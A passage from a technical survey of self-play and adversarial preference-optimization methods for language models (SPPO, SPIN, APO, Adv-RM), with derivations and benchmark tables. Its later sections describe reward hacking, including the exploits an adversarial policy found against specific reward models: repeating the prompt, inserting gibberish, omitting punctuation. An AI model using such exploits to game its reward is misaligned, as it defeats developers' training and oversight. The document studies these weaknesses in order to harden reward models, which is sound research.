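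SPPO's separate targets should make this less likely, since the loss grows whenever the winner's probability falls. Wu and colleagues present this as one of the method's main advantages. The targets don't guarantee it, because one network has to fit them for thousands of prompts at once.

IPO and SPPO differ less than the table suggests. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive IPO by maximizing the win rate against a fixed policy μ, minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, which is much like one step of a game. The best policy has the same form as in standard RLHF, with the win rate P(y ≻ μ) in place of the score and τ in place of β. If μ and the reference policy are both the current policy, this is exactly the multiplicative-weights update with η = 1/τ. With enough comparisons covering all the responses, the gaps also determine every response's probability, because the probabilities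 must sum to one. So repeated IPO and SPPO have the same target policy in each round.

SPPO and IPO differ when data is limited. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses in which the data only compares two of them. Any policy with the right probability ratio between those two minimizes the IPO loss, including one that gives nearly all the probability to the third. Their derivation also assumes that both responses in a pair are independent draws from μ. Keeping the best and worst of five responses breaks that assumption, and IPO then pushes every pair toward the same gap, even if one response was only slightly preferred. In SPPO, a response that wins 55% of the time has a smaller target than one that wins 85%, however the program chose the pair.

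DPO has a further problem with one-sided data. If one response always beats another, their Bradley-Terry scores have to be infinitely far apart, and DPO's best policy never produces the losing response, however large β is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that even when only 80% of people prefer a response, a handful of comparisons may all favor it by chance. If the reference policy produces each response half the time and τ = 1, IPO's policy would choose the winner 62% of the time instead of 100%. An exact multiplicative-weights step from the same starting point with η = 1 also gives 62%.

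### Results on language models in 2024

Wu and colleagues tested SPPO on two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, without the accompanying responses, and split them into three parts, one for each round. The method needed no new human annotation, but it relied on PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters that had already been trained on other comparison data. PairRM takes two responses together as input, so its preferences can form a cycle.

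The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. For comparison, Wu and colleagues ran DPO and IPO through the same three rounds, changing only the loss.

| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final average length (characters) |
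|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPPO | 17.1% | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 2,163 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 2,189 |
| Mistral-7B, IPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 2,760 |
| Llama-3-8B, SPPO | 22.9% | 31.7% | 35.2% | 38.8% | 2,066 |

SPPO, DPO and IPO improve by similar amounts in the first round. After that, SPPO keeps improving while DPO and IPO get worse. IPO's answers also grow from 1,676 characters before training to 2,760 at the end. SPPO's lead over DPO can't be due to length, since their final answers are about equally long.

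The size of SPPO's lead over DPO depends on which DPO model it is compared with. Snorkel AI had already trained the same Mistral model with three rounds of DPO and PairRM. That model had a length-controlled win rate of 26.4%, about 4 points above Wu and colleagues' DPO model and 2 points below SPPO. Without the length correction, SPPO leads the Snorkel model by 31.0% to 30.2%, though the Snorkel model's answers are about a quarter longer.

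SPPO also raised the Mistral model's scores on other benchmarks, though by different amounts. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests, the score rose from 12.6 to 23.3, compared with 20.7 for the Snorkel model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades 80 short conversations on a 10-point scale, SPPO raised the score only from 7.51 to 7.59. DPO lowered it to 7.09, and the Snorkel model scored 7.58.

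Wu and colleagues also had PairRM compare the trained models with each other. This test is the closest to what SPPO optimizes, since SPPO's training targets come from PairRM. SPPO beat IPO in the first two rounds, but IPO won the last one. Wu and colleagues attribute this to IPO exploiting PairRM's preference for long answers. That is plausible given how long IPO's answers became, and GPT-4 ranked SPPO above IPO. But IPO's win also means that SPPO's success on AlpacaEval can't be explained simply by its getting closer to the equilibrium under PairRM's preferences. If SPPO had reached that equilibrium, no policy could have beaten it under PairRM.

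These benchmarks measure the average quality of a model's answers according to a single GPT-4 judge. They don't show whether SPPO handles cycles better than DPO, although cycles were part of the reason for developing SPPO. No groups of people with different preferences took part.

The scores also date from 2024, when it was notable for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters to win a third of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. Later that year the researchers applied the method to Google's Gemma-2-9B. Hugging Face's *Gemma-2-9B-It-SPPO-Iter3* page reports length-controlled win rates of 48.7%, 50.9% and 53.3% over three rounds. It doesn't list a score for the model before SPPO training, so the figures show steady progress between rounds but not the total gain. SPPO has since become a standard option for other developers, and the open-source training library verl has a ready-made implementation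 in its *Recipe* collection.

### When two answers mean the same thing

SPPO treats the preference model's probabilities as accurate. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S-SPPO*, a paper from the ICML machine learning conference, that this makes training unstable. They measured how similar the winning and losing responses were in meaning and compared that with PairRM's confidence. When two answers mean the same thing, the win rate should be close to 50%, but PairRM often gave one a large advantage. They found this with three different measures of similarity. SPPO then trains the model to make one answer much more likely than the other, even though they mean nearly the same thing.

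Chen, Zhu and colleagues re-tested the Llama-3 models that Wu and colleagues released. Over the three rounds, the Arena-Hard score fell from 31.0 to 29.8 and the MT-Bench score from 8.01 to 7.93, while the AlpacaEval score rose. Chen, Zhu and colleagues call the Arena-Hard result a "severe performance collapse", which is a strong term for a drop of 1.2 points. It is fairer to say that the second and third rounds brought no benefit outside AlpacaEval.

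Their method, S-SPPO, makes two changes. The main one is to shrink the target when the answers are similar. A small separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity S between two answers runs from 0 to 1. The new win rate is

½ + (1 − S) · (P − ½)

If PairRM gives an answer a win rate of 0.9 and S is also 0.9, the adjusted win rate is 0.54, so the push on that answer is a tenth of what it was. The other change adds a term to the loss that separates the language model's internal representations of the two answers. This is meant to keep the model able to tell answers apart now that many of its targets are close to zero.

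| Length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B after three rounds, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge | |
|---|---|
| SPPO | 44.8% |
| With adjusted win rates only | 46.2% |
| With separated representations only | 45.2% |
| S-SPPO (both changes) | 47.5% |

The adjusted win rates account for more of the gain than the separated representations do. S-SPPO also ended higher on Arena-Hard (31.5) and MT-Bench (8.22). Each round still took about 66 minutes on eight high-end processors. The improvements were smaller on Mistral-7B, which gained 0.6 points on Arena-Hard.

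The choice of judge affects the score more than either change does. The same SPPO model scores 38.8% with the original GPT-4 judge and 44.8% with GPT-4 Turbo, while S-SPPO adds about 2 or 3 points under either judge. The comparison is also between a new training run and models that another team trained, so some of the gain may come from differences in set-up. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested the two changes separately only on AlpacaEval, where SPPO had been improving all along, so it is still unclear whether overconfidence on similar answers caused the decline on the other two benchmarks.

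Razin and colleagues provide independent evidence that similar pairs cause problems. They found that the more alike the model's internal representations of two responses are, the more DPO tends to lower the probability of the preferred one. Removing such pairs from the data largely prevented the loss of refusals. Their analysis covers losses that depend only on the gap between the two responses, so it doesn't carry over directly to SPPO.

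Chen, Zhu and colleagues prove that the adjusted win rates still define a game in which the two players' shares add up to one, so the usual convergence results apply. But the adjustment can change the equilibrium policy. In the three-response cycle with equal majorities, suppose y₁ and y₂ have a similarity of 0.5 and neither resembles y₃. The adjustment halves the margin between y₁ and y₂, which shifts the equilibrium from a third each to 40%, 40% and 20%. The two similar responses' combined probability rises from two-thirds to 80%, although nobody's preferences have changed.

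This is reasonable if PairRM's margin was an error, but sometimes people care a great deal about a small difference in wording. A single "not" can reverse an answer's meaning, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that general-purpose similarity models may miss such details, particularly in mathematics and code. They argue that the adjustment can only weaken a preference between two answers, never reverse it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, S-SPPO scored slightly higher than SPPO with Llama-3 (78.9% against 78.2%). Weakening a preference is still a problem for questions on which people disagree, because the method treats a real majority for one of two similar-looking answers as closer to a tie than it was.

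## The case for imitating human answers through self-play

Chen and colleagues introduced self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which trains a language model using only prompts with one good answer each. SPIN treats that answer as better than whatever the model writes, so it needs no preference judgments, unlike SPPO, which relies on a preference model to judge the language model's answers.

Developers usually have such data already, because they use it for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which normally comes before RLHF. SFT raises the probability of each example answer, but repeating it eventually stops helping. When Chen and colleagues gave a fine-tuned model another pass through the same data, its average score on six benchmarks fell from 58.14 to 57.23, although its answers were still worse than the examples. They designed SPIN to learn from the remaining differences between the model's answers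 and the examples.

### Two roles for one model

Each round of SPIN involves two versions of one model. The version from the previous round, called the opponent, writes an answer to every prompt. The new version, called the main player, starts as a copy of the opponent and trains to tell the human answers from the opponent's. It then becomes the opponent for the next round. (Chen and colleagues call the example answers human, though the ones in their experiment came from ChatGPT.)

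A generative adversarial network needs two networks for these roles. SPIN needs only one, and the reason lies in how Chen and colleagues derive its loss. They start with a function f(x, y) that should be high for human answers and low for the opponent's. If y is the human answer to prompt x and y′ is the opponent's, training f means minimizing the average of

−log σ(f(x, y) − f(x, y′))

This is the loss that fits a reward model in standard RLHF, except that the human answer always counts as the winner. The next opponent should then write answers that f rates as human, without moving too far from the current model πₜ. So it should maximize

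E[f(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ πₜ)

As in standard RLHF, the best policy is proportional to πₜ(y|x) · exp(f(x, y)/λ). Chen and colleagues restrict f to functions of the form λ · log(π(y|x)/πₜ(y|x)), where π is a policy that the network can represent. For any such f, the best next opponent is π itself. Training the discriminator therefore also produces the next policy, and the two steps become one loss:

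−log σ( λ log[π(y|x)/πₜ(y|x)] − λ log[π(y′|x)/πₜ(y′|x)] )

This is the DPO loss with λ in place of β, the human answer as the winner, the opponent's answer as the loser, and the previous round's model as the reference policy. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes NVIDIA's toolkit for training language models, calls the two losses identical. But DPO learns from people's choices between two answers, while SPIN assumes the human answer wins every comparison. DPO also normally runs once on a fixed dataset, while SPIN needs new losing answers each round as the model improves.

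### Where training can stop

Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN training stops changing the model only when the model's distribution of answers equals that of the human data. The theorem assumes that some setting of the network's parameters can reproduce the human distribution exactly.

Suppose the current model already matches the distribution of human answers. The two answers in each pair then come from the same distribution, so either order is equally likely. If a new policy produces a gap of t on some pair, it produces a gap of −t when the answers are swapped. Because the loss is convex, its average over t and −t is at least its value at zero, which is log 2. Leaving the policy unchanged gives a loss of exactly log 2, so no change can lower it.

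If the model doesn't match the human distribution, some change does lower the loss. For small λ, switching to the human distribution lowers it by about λ/2 times

KL(π_data ‖ πₜ) + KL(πₜ ‖ π_data)

where π_data is the human distribution. This sum is positive unless the two distributions are equal.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach this point. A second result from the same paper gives the outcome of one round with a perfect fit, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to

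πₜ(y|x) · [π_data(y|x) / πₜ(y|x)]^(1/λ)

Suppose 60% of human answers to a prompt are A and 40% are B, and the model currently gives each half the time. With λ = 1, one round takes the model to exactly 60% A. With λ = 5, it moves only to 52%. With λ = 0.1, it overshoots to 98%, and DPO with β = 0.1 would also end up there if 60% of people preferred A. Further rounds at λ = 0.1 would make the model swing ever more widely between the two answers, because when each round is fitted perfectly, the model approaches the human distribution only if λ is above one half.

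Chen and colleagues used 0.1 for the first three rounds and 5 for the last. Real training stops long before a perfect fit, so the model never changes this much. But this means the theorem describes a match with human answers under an ideal procedure, much as with SPPO's large η.

### Results from early 2024

The experiment used zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on 200,000 dialogues from the UltraChat dataset. Chen and colleagues took 50,000 prompts from the same dialogues, so SPIN used no new examples. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's machine answers, which doubled the number of pairs to 100,000.

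They measured the results on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks that includes GSM8K for math, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions and MMLU for general knowledge. They compared these results with those of a model trained from the same checkpoint using DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs judged by GPT-4.

| | Average of six | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
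| Before SPIN | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 5.94 |
| Round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 6.46 |
| Round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 6.65 |
| Round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 6.78 |
| Round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | – |
| DPO | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 | – |

SPIN passed the DPO model in the second round without any preference data. About half of its final lead comes from GSM8K, and DPO stayed slightly ahead on TruthfulQA. Running DPO after SPIN raised the average to 64.05 and TruthfulQA to 60.07, so the preference pairs contained useful information that the example answers did not.

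More than three quarters of SPIN's own gain came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, while its MMLU score fell slightly. This suggests that the model learned how to present answers more than it learned new facts, and Chen and colleagues' sample outputs also suggest this. When asked how people in Southampton commute, the original model gave precise percentages that it had probably made up. After one round, it began by saying that it lacked current statistics, as the example answer did. But when asked about economic growth in Horsham, the model from the third round opened with a similar disclaimer and then quoted exact growth forecasts that were not in the example answer.

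These scores belong to the models of early 2024. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* compares SPIN with ordinary SFT on newer models, again with 50,000 UltraChat examples. Averaged over the four benchmarks in its main comparison, the results are:

| | Before training | SFT | SPIN, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (instruction-following) | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 |
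| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 |

SPIN and SFT score within 0.2 points of each other on all three models. The four benchmarks don't include GSM8K or TruthfulQA, where SPIN had gained the most, but the comparison gives little reason to expect a general advantage over SFT.

### Instability and two successors

Other researchers soon found that SPIN's performance could drop from one round to the next. In *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the official code draws the losing answers evenly from the two previous models, while the published algorithm uses only the latest one. In their tests on Google's small Gemma-2B model, this mixture did better than the latest model alone. An opponent that mixed all earlier versions, a game theory technique called fictitious play, also gave promising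 results from the third round on.

Two later papers from one group at Nanjing University and Alibaba trace the instability to the loss. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPACE* that the gap between human and machine answers closes as the model improves. If the two answers in a pair are identical, the loss is log 2 for every policy, so it provides no basis for choosing between policies.

That is true of a single pair, but training still has a target once the model matches the human data overall. Chen and colleagues prove that the matching policy is then optimal, and that with this loss no other policy is. The useful signal does fade near that point, because most of the difference between two answers is then due to chance.

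The SPACE paper's second finding, which is harder to dismiss, is that the human answers became less probable during SPIN training than they had been under the previous model. The gap between human and machine answers kept growing only because the machine answers lost probability faster. DPO has the same weakness, and SPACE deals with it much as SPPO does, by treating the two answers separately. It classifies each answer on its own as human or machine, a technique called noise contrastive estimation.

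*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposed a different remedy, T-SPIN. It adds a third answer, written by the initial model before any self-play, to the human answer and the previous model's answer. The loss favors the human answer over the previous model's, and the previous model's over the initial model's. The second comparison still provides a training signal when the first provides little. T-SPIN also drops the reference policy. Under SPIN, a human answer can have a higher log ratio than the machine answer even though the model is less likely to generate it. Wang and colleagues found this in nearly half of their samples.

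Let u and v be the log ratios of the human and machine answers, as in the comparison of DPO and SPPO. Let a, b and c be the log probabilities of the human answer, the previous model's answer and the initial model's answer. With the settings from the two papers, the losses are:

| Method | Loss for one prompt |
|---|---|
| SPIN | −log σ(λ(u − v)) |
| SPACE | −log σ(u) − log σ(−v) |
| T-SPIN (after the first round) | −log σ(a − b) − 0.1 · log σ(b − c) |

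SPIN's loss, like DPO's, depends only on the difference between the log ratios of the human answer and the model's own answer, so it is the same when they are −1 and −2 as when they are 0.5 and −0.5. SPACE's loss is 1.44 in the first case and 0.95 in the second, so it favors keeping the human answer likely.

Both papers ran five rounds on the Zephyr model that Chen and colleagues had used. Each reports an average over ten benchmarks, but the two sets differ.

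| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, in the SPACE paper | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| SPACE | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |
| SPIN, in the T-SPIN paper | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

SPIN peaks in the third round in both papers and then drops by 0.5 to 1 point, while its successors keep improving. The T-SPIN comparison is somewhat unfair to SPIN, because each round used only the latest model's answers, without the mixing that Alami and colleagues had found helpful. Still, T-SPIN clearly benefits from older answers, since it finished at 43.47 with the comparison to the initial model and 41.79 without it.

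Of the two successors, SPACE reaches the human distribution in one round and stays there if the fit is perfect, while T-SPIN generally moves away from it. Suppose human answers are 60% A and 40% B, the initial model gave each answer half the time, and the current model already matches the human split. T-SPIN's loss is lowest for a policy that gives A only 51% of the time. Without a reference policy, the first part of the loss pushes two equally human-looking answers toward equal probability, however common each is among people. The benchmarks mostly test whether an answer is correct, so they would not reveal this.

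### Whether imitation keeps people's different views

A model that matched the distribution of human answers would keep its variety. If 60% of the people who wrote answers gave short ones and 40% gave long ones, the model would give short answers 60% of the time and long ones 40% of the time. If the same 60% preferred short answers, standard RLHF could exaggerate that majority, as DPO does in the example above, and an unpenalized equilibrium policy would give only short answers.

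This is the best argument for connecting SPIN with diverse preferences, although Chen and colleagues present the method as a way to get more out of existing data. The argument applies equally to ordinary SFT, whose loss is also lowest when the model matches the data. Yet *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) names poor diversity as one of SFT's main limitations, so a loss with the right target can still produce a model with too little variety.

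The example answers also record what people wrote, which is different from what they prefer to read. Someone who writes long answers may like short ones, and people who wrote nothing have no influence on the target. When a prompt has only one answer, the data can't show that people disagree about it. The model can learn a mixture of views only by generalizing across similar prompts answered by different people.

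SPIN also counts the model's own answer as the loser even if most people would prefer it. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* warns that for a sizable share of prompts, the example answer may be no better than the model's, or even partly worse. Training then pushes the model away from answers that some people would have chosen. Asking people to compare answers avoids this problem because they can recognize a better answer than they could write. SPIN cannot aim beyond its examples, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers limits performance.

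The example answers in the experiments came from ChatGPT, not from people. In *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, Ding and colleagues (2023) describe building UltraChat by having two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other, one as the user and one as the assistant. They told the copy playing the user to adopt various personalities, but the answers all came from the same assistant. They checked the dataset for variety of wording and topic, which is different from variety of opinion. Chen and colleagues mention that OpenAI's models produced the dialogues, but elsewhere in their paper they describe the data as human-annotated.

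Alami and colleagues, both papers by Wang and colleagues, and the comparison on Qwen3 models also used UltraChat. Their results therefore show how well a smaller model can learn to imitate ChatGPT. OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT with RLHF, so if pooling people's preferences had narrowed its answers, SPIN would copy that narrower range.

None of these studies measured whether the trained model expresses a range of views. That would require collecting answers from people who disagree, sampling the model many times on the same questions, and checking whether each view appears about as often in the samples as it does among the writers. The closest available measurement is in *RSPO* (2025), which studies self-play with added penalties for moving away from a reference policy. It compares the first 200 tokens of 16 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt and finds that one type of KL penalty increased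 their variety the most. Its measure, Self-BLEU, counts overlapping phrases, so 16 differently worded answers that all took the same side would still score as diverse.

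## The case for training the reward model against an adversary

SPIN needs no separate reward model because it always treats the example answer as the preferred one. Developers can use the same rule to help keep a reward model accurate as the policy's responses drift away from the ones that people compared. They usually address that drift by asking people to compare new responses, which takes time and money.

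Adversarial training keeps the reward model and retrains it on responses that expose its weaknesses. In Adversarial Preference Optimization (APO), these responses come from the policy itself. In Bukharin and colleagues' Adv-RM, they come from a second policy trained only to fool the reward model.

### Golden answers and two limits

APO needs a set of prompts that each have a "golden" answer, ideally one that a person has written with care. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* gives the objective as

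min over r, max over π: E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, y*)]

where y is the policy's answer to prompt x and y* is the golden one. The policy π trains to raise the average score of its answers, as in standard RLHF. The reward model r trains to push that average down relative to the golden answers' average. Both have to respect a limit:

KL(π ‖ π₀) < η₁ for the policy

KL(P ‖ Q) < η₂ for the reward model

The limit on the policy keeps it near the reference policy π₀. In the limit on the reward model, P is the true probability that a person prefers one response to another, and Q is that probability as calculated from the model's scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. This second limit keeps the reward model from getting worse at predicting what people prefer as it learns to spot golden answers.

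In practice, the reward model minimizes a sum of two losses:

average of −log σ(r(x, y*) − r(x, y)) over the golden answers and the policy's answers

\+ β₂ · average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over the human comparisons

The β₂ term is the ordinary reward-model loss. It can replace the limit on KL(P ‖ Q) because the two differ only by a constant that doesn't depend on the reward model. The other term replaces the plain difference in scores, which a reward model could widen without limit, with a loss that levels off once the golden answer scores well above the other answer.

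Each round then goes as follows:

1. The policy answers the prompts that have golden answers.
2. A new reward model trains on the golden pairs and the human comparisons.
3. The policy writes four answers to each of a separate set of prompts, and the reward model scores them.
4. The policy trains on the scored answers, using DPO or another existing method.

### What the golden answers added

The researchers used the public Helpful and Harmless dataset, which has about 86,000 training prompts, each with a human comparison. They assigned 20,000 prompts to the reward model and 66,000 to the policy. They lacked the resources to collect golden answers from people, so they asked GPT-4 for them. About 5,000 of those requests failed because the conversations broke OpenAI's content rules, so they used stock refusals instead. The policies were two 7-billion-parameter models built on Meta's LLaMA and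 LLaMA 2.

The table shows how often each reward model agreed with people's choices on the test comparisons. It also shows the calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted probability of a choice and how often people made it.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only (20,000 prompts) | 63.0% | 0.019 |
| APO, round 1 | 66.7% | 0.033 |
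| APO, round 2 | 67.1% | 0.025 |
| APO, round 3 | 67.6% | 0.031 |
| Round 1 without the golden pairs | 63.5% | 0.041 |
| Round 1 with the plain difference in scores | 63.9% | 0.067 |
| Round 1 without the reward model's KL limit | 56.6% | 0.167 |
| Human comparisons only (all 86,000 prompts) | 72.3% | 0.010 |

The golden pairs raised accuracy by about 4 points, while extra training without them added almost nothing. More human comparisons would have helped more, since the model trained on the full dataset reached 72.3% accuracy and was much better calibrated. APO can therefore partly replace annotation, roughly as its developers intended.

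Without its KL limit, the reward model predicted people's choices only slightly better than a coin toss. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove a result that explains why. When a reward model trains only to rank one source's answers above a policy's, the ideal score is

log[probability that the source gives y / probability that the policy gives y]

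plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here the source was GPT-4, so the score measured how typical an answer was of GPT-4, which is a poor guide to which of two ordinary answers people prefer.

The researchers trained LLaMA 2 models on the scored answers using DPO, RRHF and rejection sampling. RRHF makes higher-scoring answers more likely than lower-scoring ones, and rejection sampling fine-tunes the policy on the best of its four answers. To test the policies, the researchers had GPT-4 compare the trained models with the same model before preference training.

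| Training method | Wins / ties / losses with the ordinary reward model | With the APO reward model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.9% / 16.2% / 14.9% | 74.2% / 10.9% / 14.9% |
| RRHF | 62.8% / 27.0% / 10.2% | 69.6% / 20.8% / 9.5% |
| Rejection sampling | 35.8% / 43.3% / 20.9% | 36.4% / 42.2% / 21.4% |

With DPO, APO turned ties into wins and left the share of losses unchanged. The gain for rejection sampling is too small to mean much.

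GPT-4 both supplied the golden answers and judged the results, so it may have favored answers that resemble its own. A separate reward model trained on human comparisons also scored the APO versions higher, so any bias in GPT-4's judging can't explain the whole gain. But the same reward model's scores show that golden answers also help without adversarial training. The LLaMA 2 model averaged 2.31 after simple fine-tuning on them, compared with 1.62 for APO using rejection sampling, 2.30 using RRHF and 2.63 using DPO. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* concludes that golden answers are more useful for training the reward model than for direct fine-tuning, but in these scores that is clear only for DPO.

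### Evidence for updating the reward model during training

Most of the reward model's improvement came in round 1, when the policy producing the answers had not yet trained against any reward model. Accuracy rose from 63.0% to 66.7% in that round, and two more rounds added less than one percentage point. The DPO and RRHF results come from a single round, so they are better evidence for the value of golden answers than for the value of repeated updates.

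Only rejection sampling ran for three rounds. Its policy's lead over one that used a fixed reward model grew over the rounds, which supports APO's main idea. Continuing to train the previous round's reward model, instead of starting again from LLaMA, gave the best policy in round 2. But the calibration error rose from 0.057 in round 1 to 0.093 in round 3, and by then the reward model could no longer improve the policy.

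*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) gives a general reason to expect that training against an adversary will be harder to stabilize, since the policy trains on a score that keeps changing. But a fixed score also has problems, as Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*.

"Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models" trains small open models to answer like OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. Its discriminator is a reward model that learns to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above the small model's, much as APO's does with golden pairs, but without human comparisons. When the discriminator was trained first and then frozen, the small model began reward hacking after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When both models kept training, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

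The final models were also better than those produced by ordinary fine-tuning. On the main test set, GPT-4o gave the 14-billion-parameter student a score of 50.0 before training, 50.6 after fine-tuning on GPT-5-Chat's answers and 52.1 after adversarial training. GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7. Chi and colleagues picked the highest-scoring checkpoint among those whose answers were of acceptable length, which inflates the results a little. The method also depends on initial training for the discriminator. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 it reached with ordinary fine-tuning.

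Ma and colleagues worked on the remaining instability. A discriminator that sees only the policy's latest answers can forget older mistakes, which the policy may then repeat. It can also overreact to a temporary shift in those answers. Suppose GPT-5-Chat gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the current policy does the reverse. The ideal score for A is then higher than for B by log 16, or 2.77. If recent versions of the policy gave each answer half the time, and half of the discriminator's training pairs come from them, the difference falls to 2.01.

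Mixing in older answers this way raised performance by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over training on new answers alone, with the same amount of discriminator training. The discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance once, down from six times. SPIN's successors benefited from older answers too, so this looks like a fairly general remedy for training against an opponent that keeps changing.

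Other researchers have applied the idea more widely. *Cooper* (2025) updates the policy and reward model together, using rule-based checks to identify answers that are certainly correct, and finds that this reduces reward hacking. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a general shift from separately trained reward models toward ones that develop with the policy.

*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses discriminators for a different purpose, to keep the policy close to the reference policy. The discriminators compare the two policies' internal representations of a response, and the policy trains to make them hard to tell apart while also minimizing the DPO loss. The penalty acts like a KL limit on meaning instead of wording. It raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 27.8% to 29.7% for a 2-billion-parameter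 Gemma model and from 32.3% to 33.9% for Llama-3-8B. However, the policy can inherit the reference policy's flaws, since it trains to resemble that model internally.

### Training a policy to fool the reward model

APO corrects the reward model mistakes that its own policy happens to reveal. Before RLHF begins, Bukharin and colleagues instead search for poor responses that the reward model scores highly.

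The search needs some way to recognize a poor response without asking people. Bukharin and colleagues use a second reward model. If two reward models give very different scores to the same response, at least one must be wrong about it, and this happens most often with unfamiliar responses. Simply looking for the largest disagreement isn't enough, though, because both models may like a response and differ only in how much. So they train the adversarial policy with the reward

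R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) is above a threshold T(x)

R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

R₁ is the reward model under attack and R₂ is the second one, with both models' scores rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is the average score that R₁ gives to an ordinary model's answers to the same prompt. The constant C ensures that any response below the threshold earns less than one above it, so the adversary first has to learn to produce responses that score above the threshold.

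The experiments used values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. With λ at 10 and a threshold of 0, a response that both reward models score at 1 gets a reward of 1 − 10 = −9, while one that R₁ scores at 1 and R₂ at −2 gets 1 + 20 = 21. The adversary therefore gains far more by lowering R₂'s score than by raising R₁'s any further. In a simulated test, 93% of attacks succeeded with this imbalance, 16% without it, and none without the threshold.

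Bukharin and colleagues then keep only the responses for which the two reward models' scores are unusually far apart compared with ordinary answers. They pair each one with a better-than-average answer from the ordinary model, label the adversarial response as worse, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons. They train a new reward model on the combined data and repeat the search against it. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working.

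No person checks these labels. Bukharin and colleagues tested the assumption behind them in a simulation that used a large reward model in place of human judgment. A larger gap between R₁ and R₂ went with lower quality among the adversary's responses (a correlation of −0.70), but the gap was almost uncorrelated with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05). This supports using extreme disagreement to find bad responses, but not penalizing every response on which reward models differ.

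### What the attacks found and what training gained

The attacks worked on three large reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard test of how well reward models pick the better response. An attack counted as successful if the reward model scored the adversarial response higher than the ordinary one but the judge preferred the ordinary one.

| Reward model under attack | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
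|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Human judges found that training a policy for too long against the same reward models produced successful attacks only 18% to 24% of the time. They judged just 50 pairs per method, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

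Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest one rewarded answers without punctuation. Llama 405B may have missed some of the gibberish, which would explain its 24%. Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another, so developers have to search for new attacks on each model they want to protect.

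Bukharin and colleagues then used the strengthened reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RLHF. The policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model before reward hacking set in. At its best, it was only slightly better than the best policy trained with an ordinary reward model, so the main benefit is a wider margin for error when developers can't tell exactly when to stop training.

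The reward model's RewardBench score rose from 83.3 to 84.0. Its scores rose on difficult chat questions (61.2 to 64.0) and reasoning (89.4 to 90.7), but fell slightly on easier chat and safety. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, probably because the pairs resemble each other and the reward model overfits to them.

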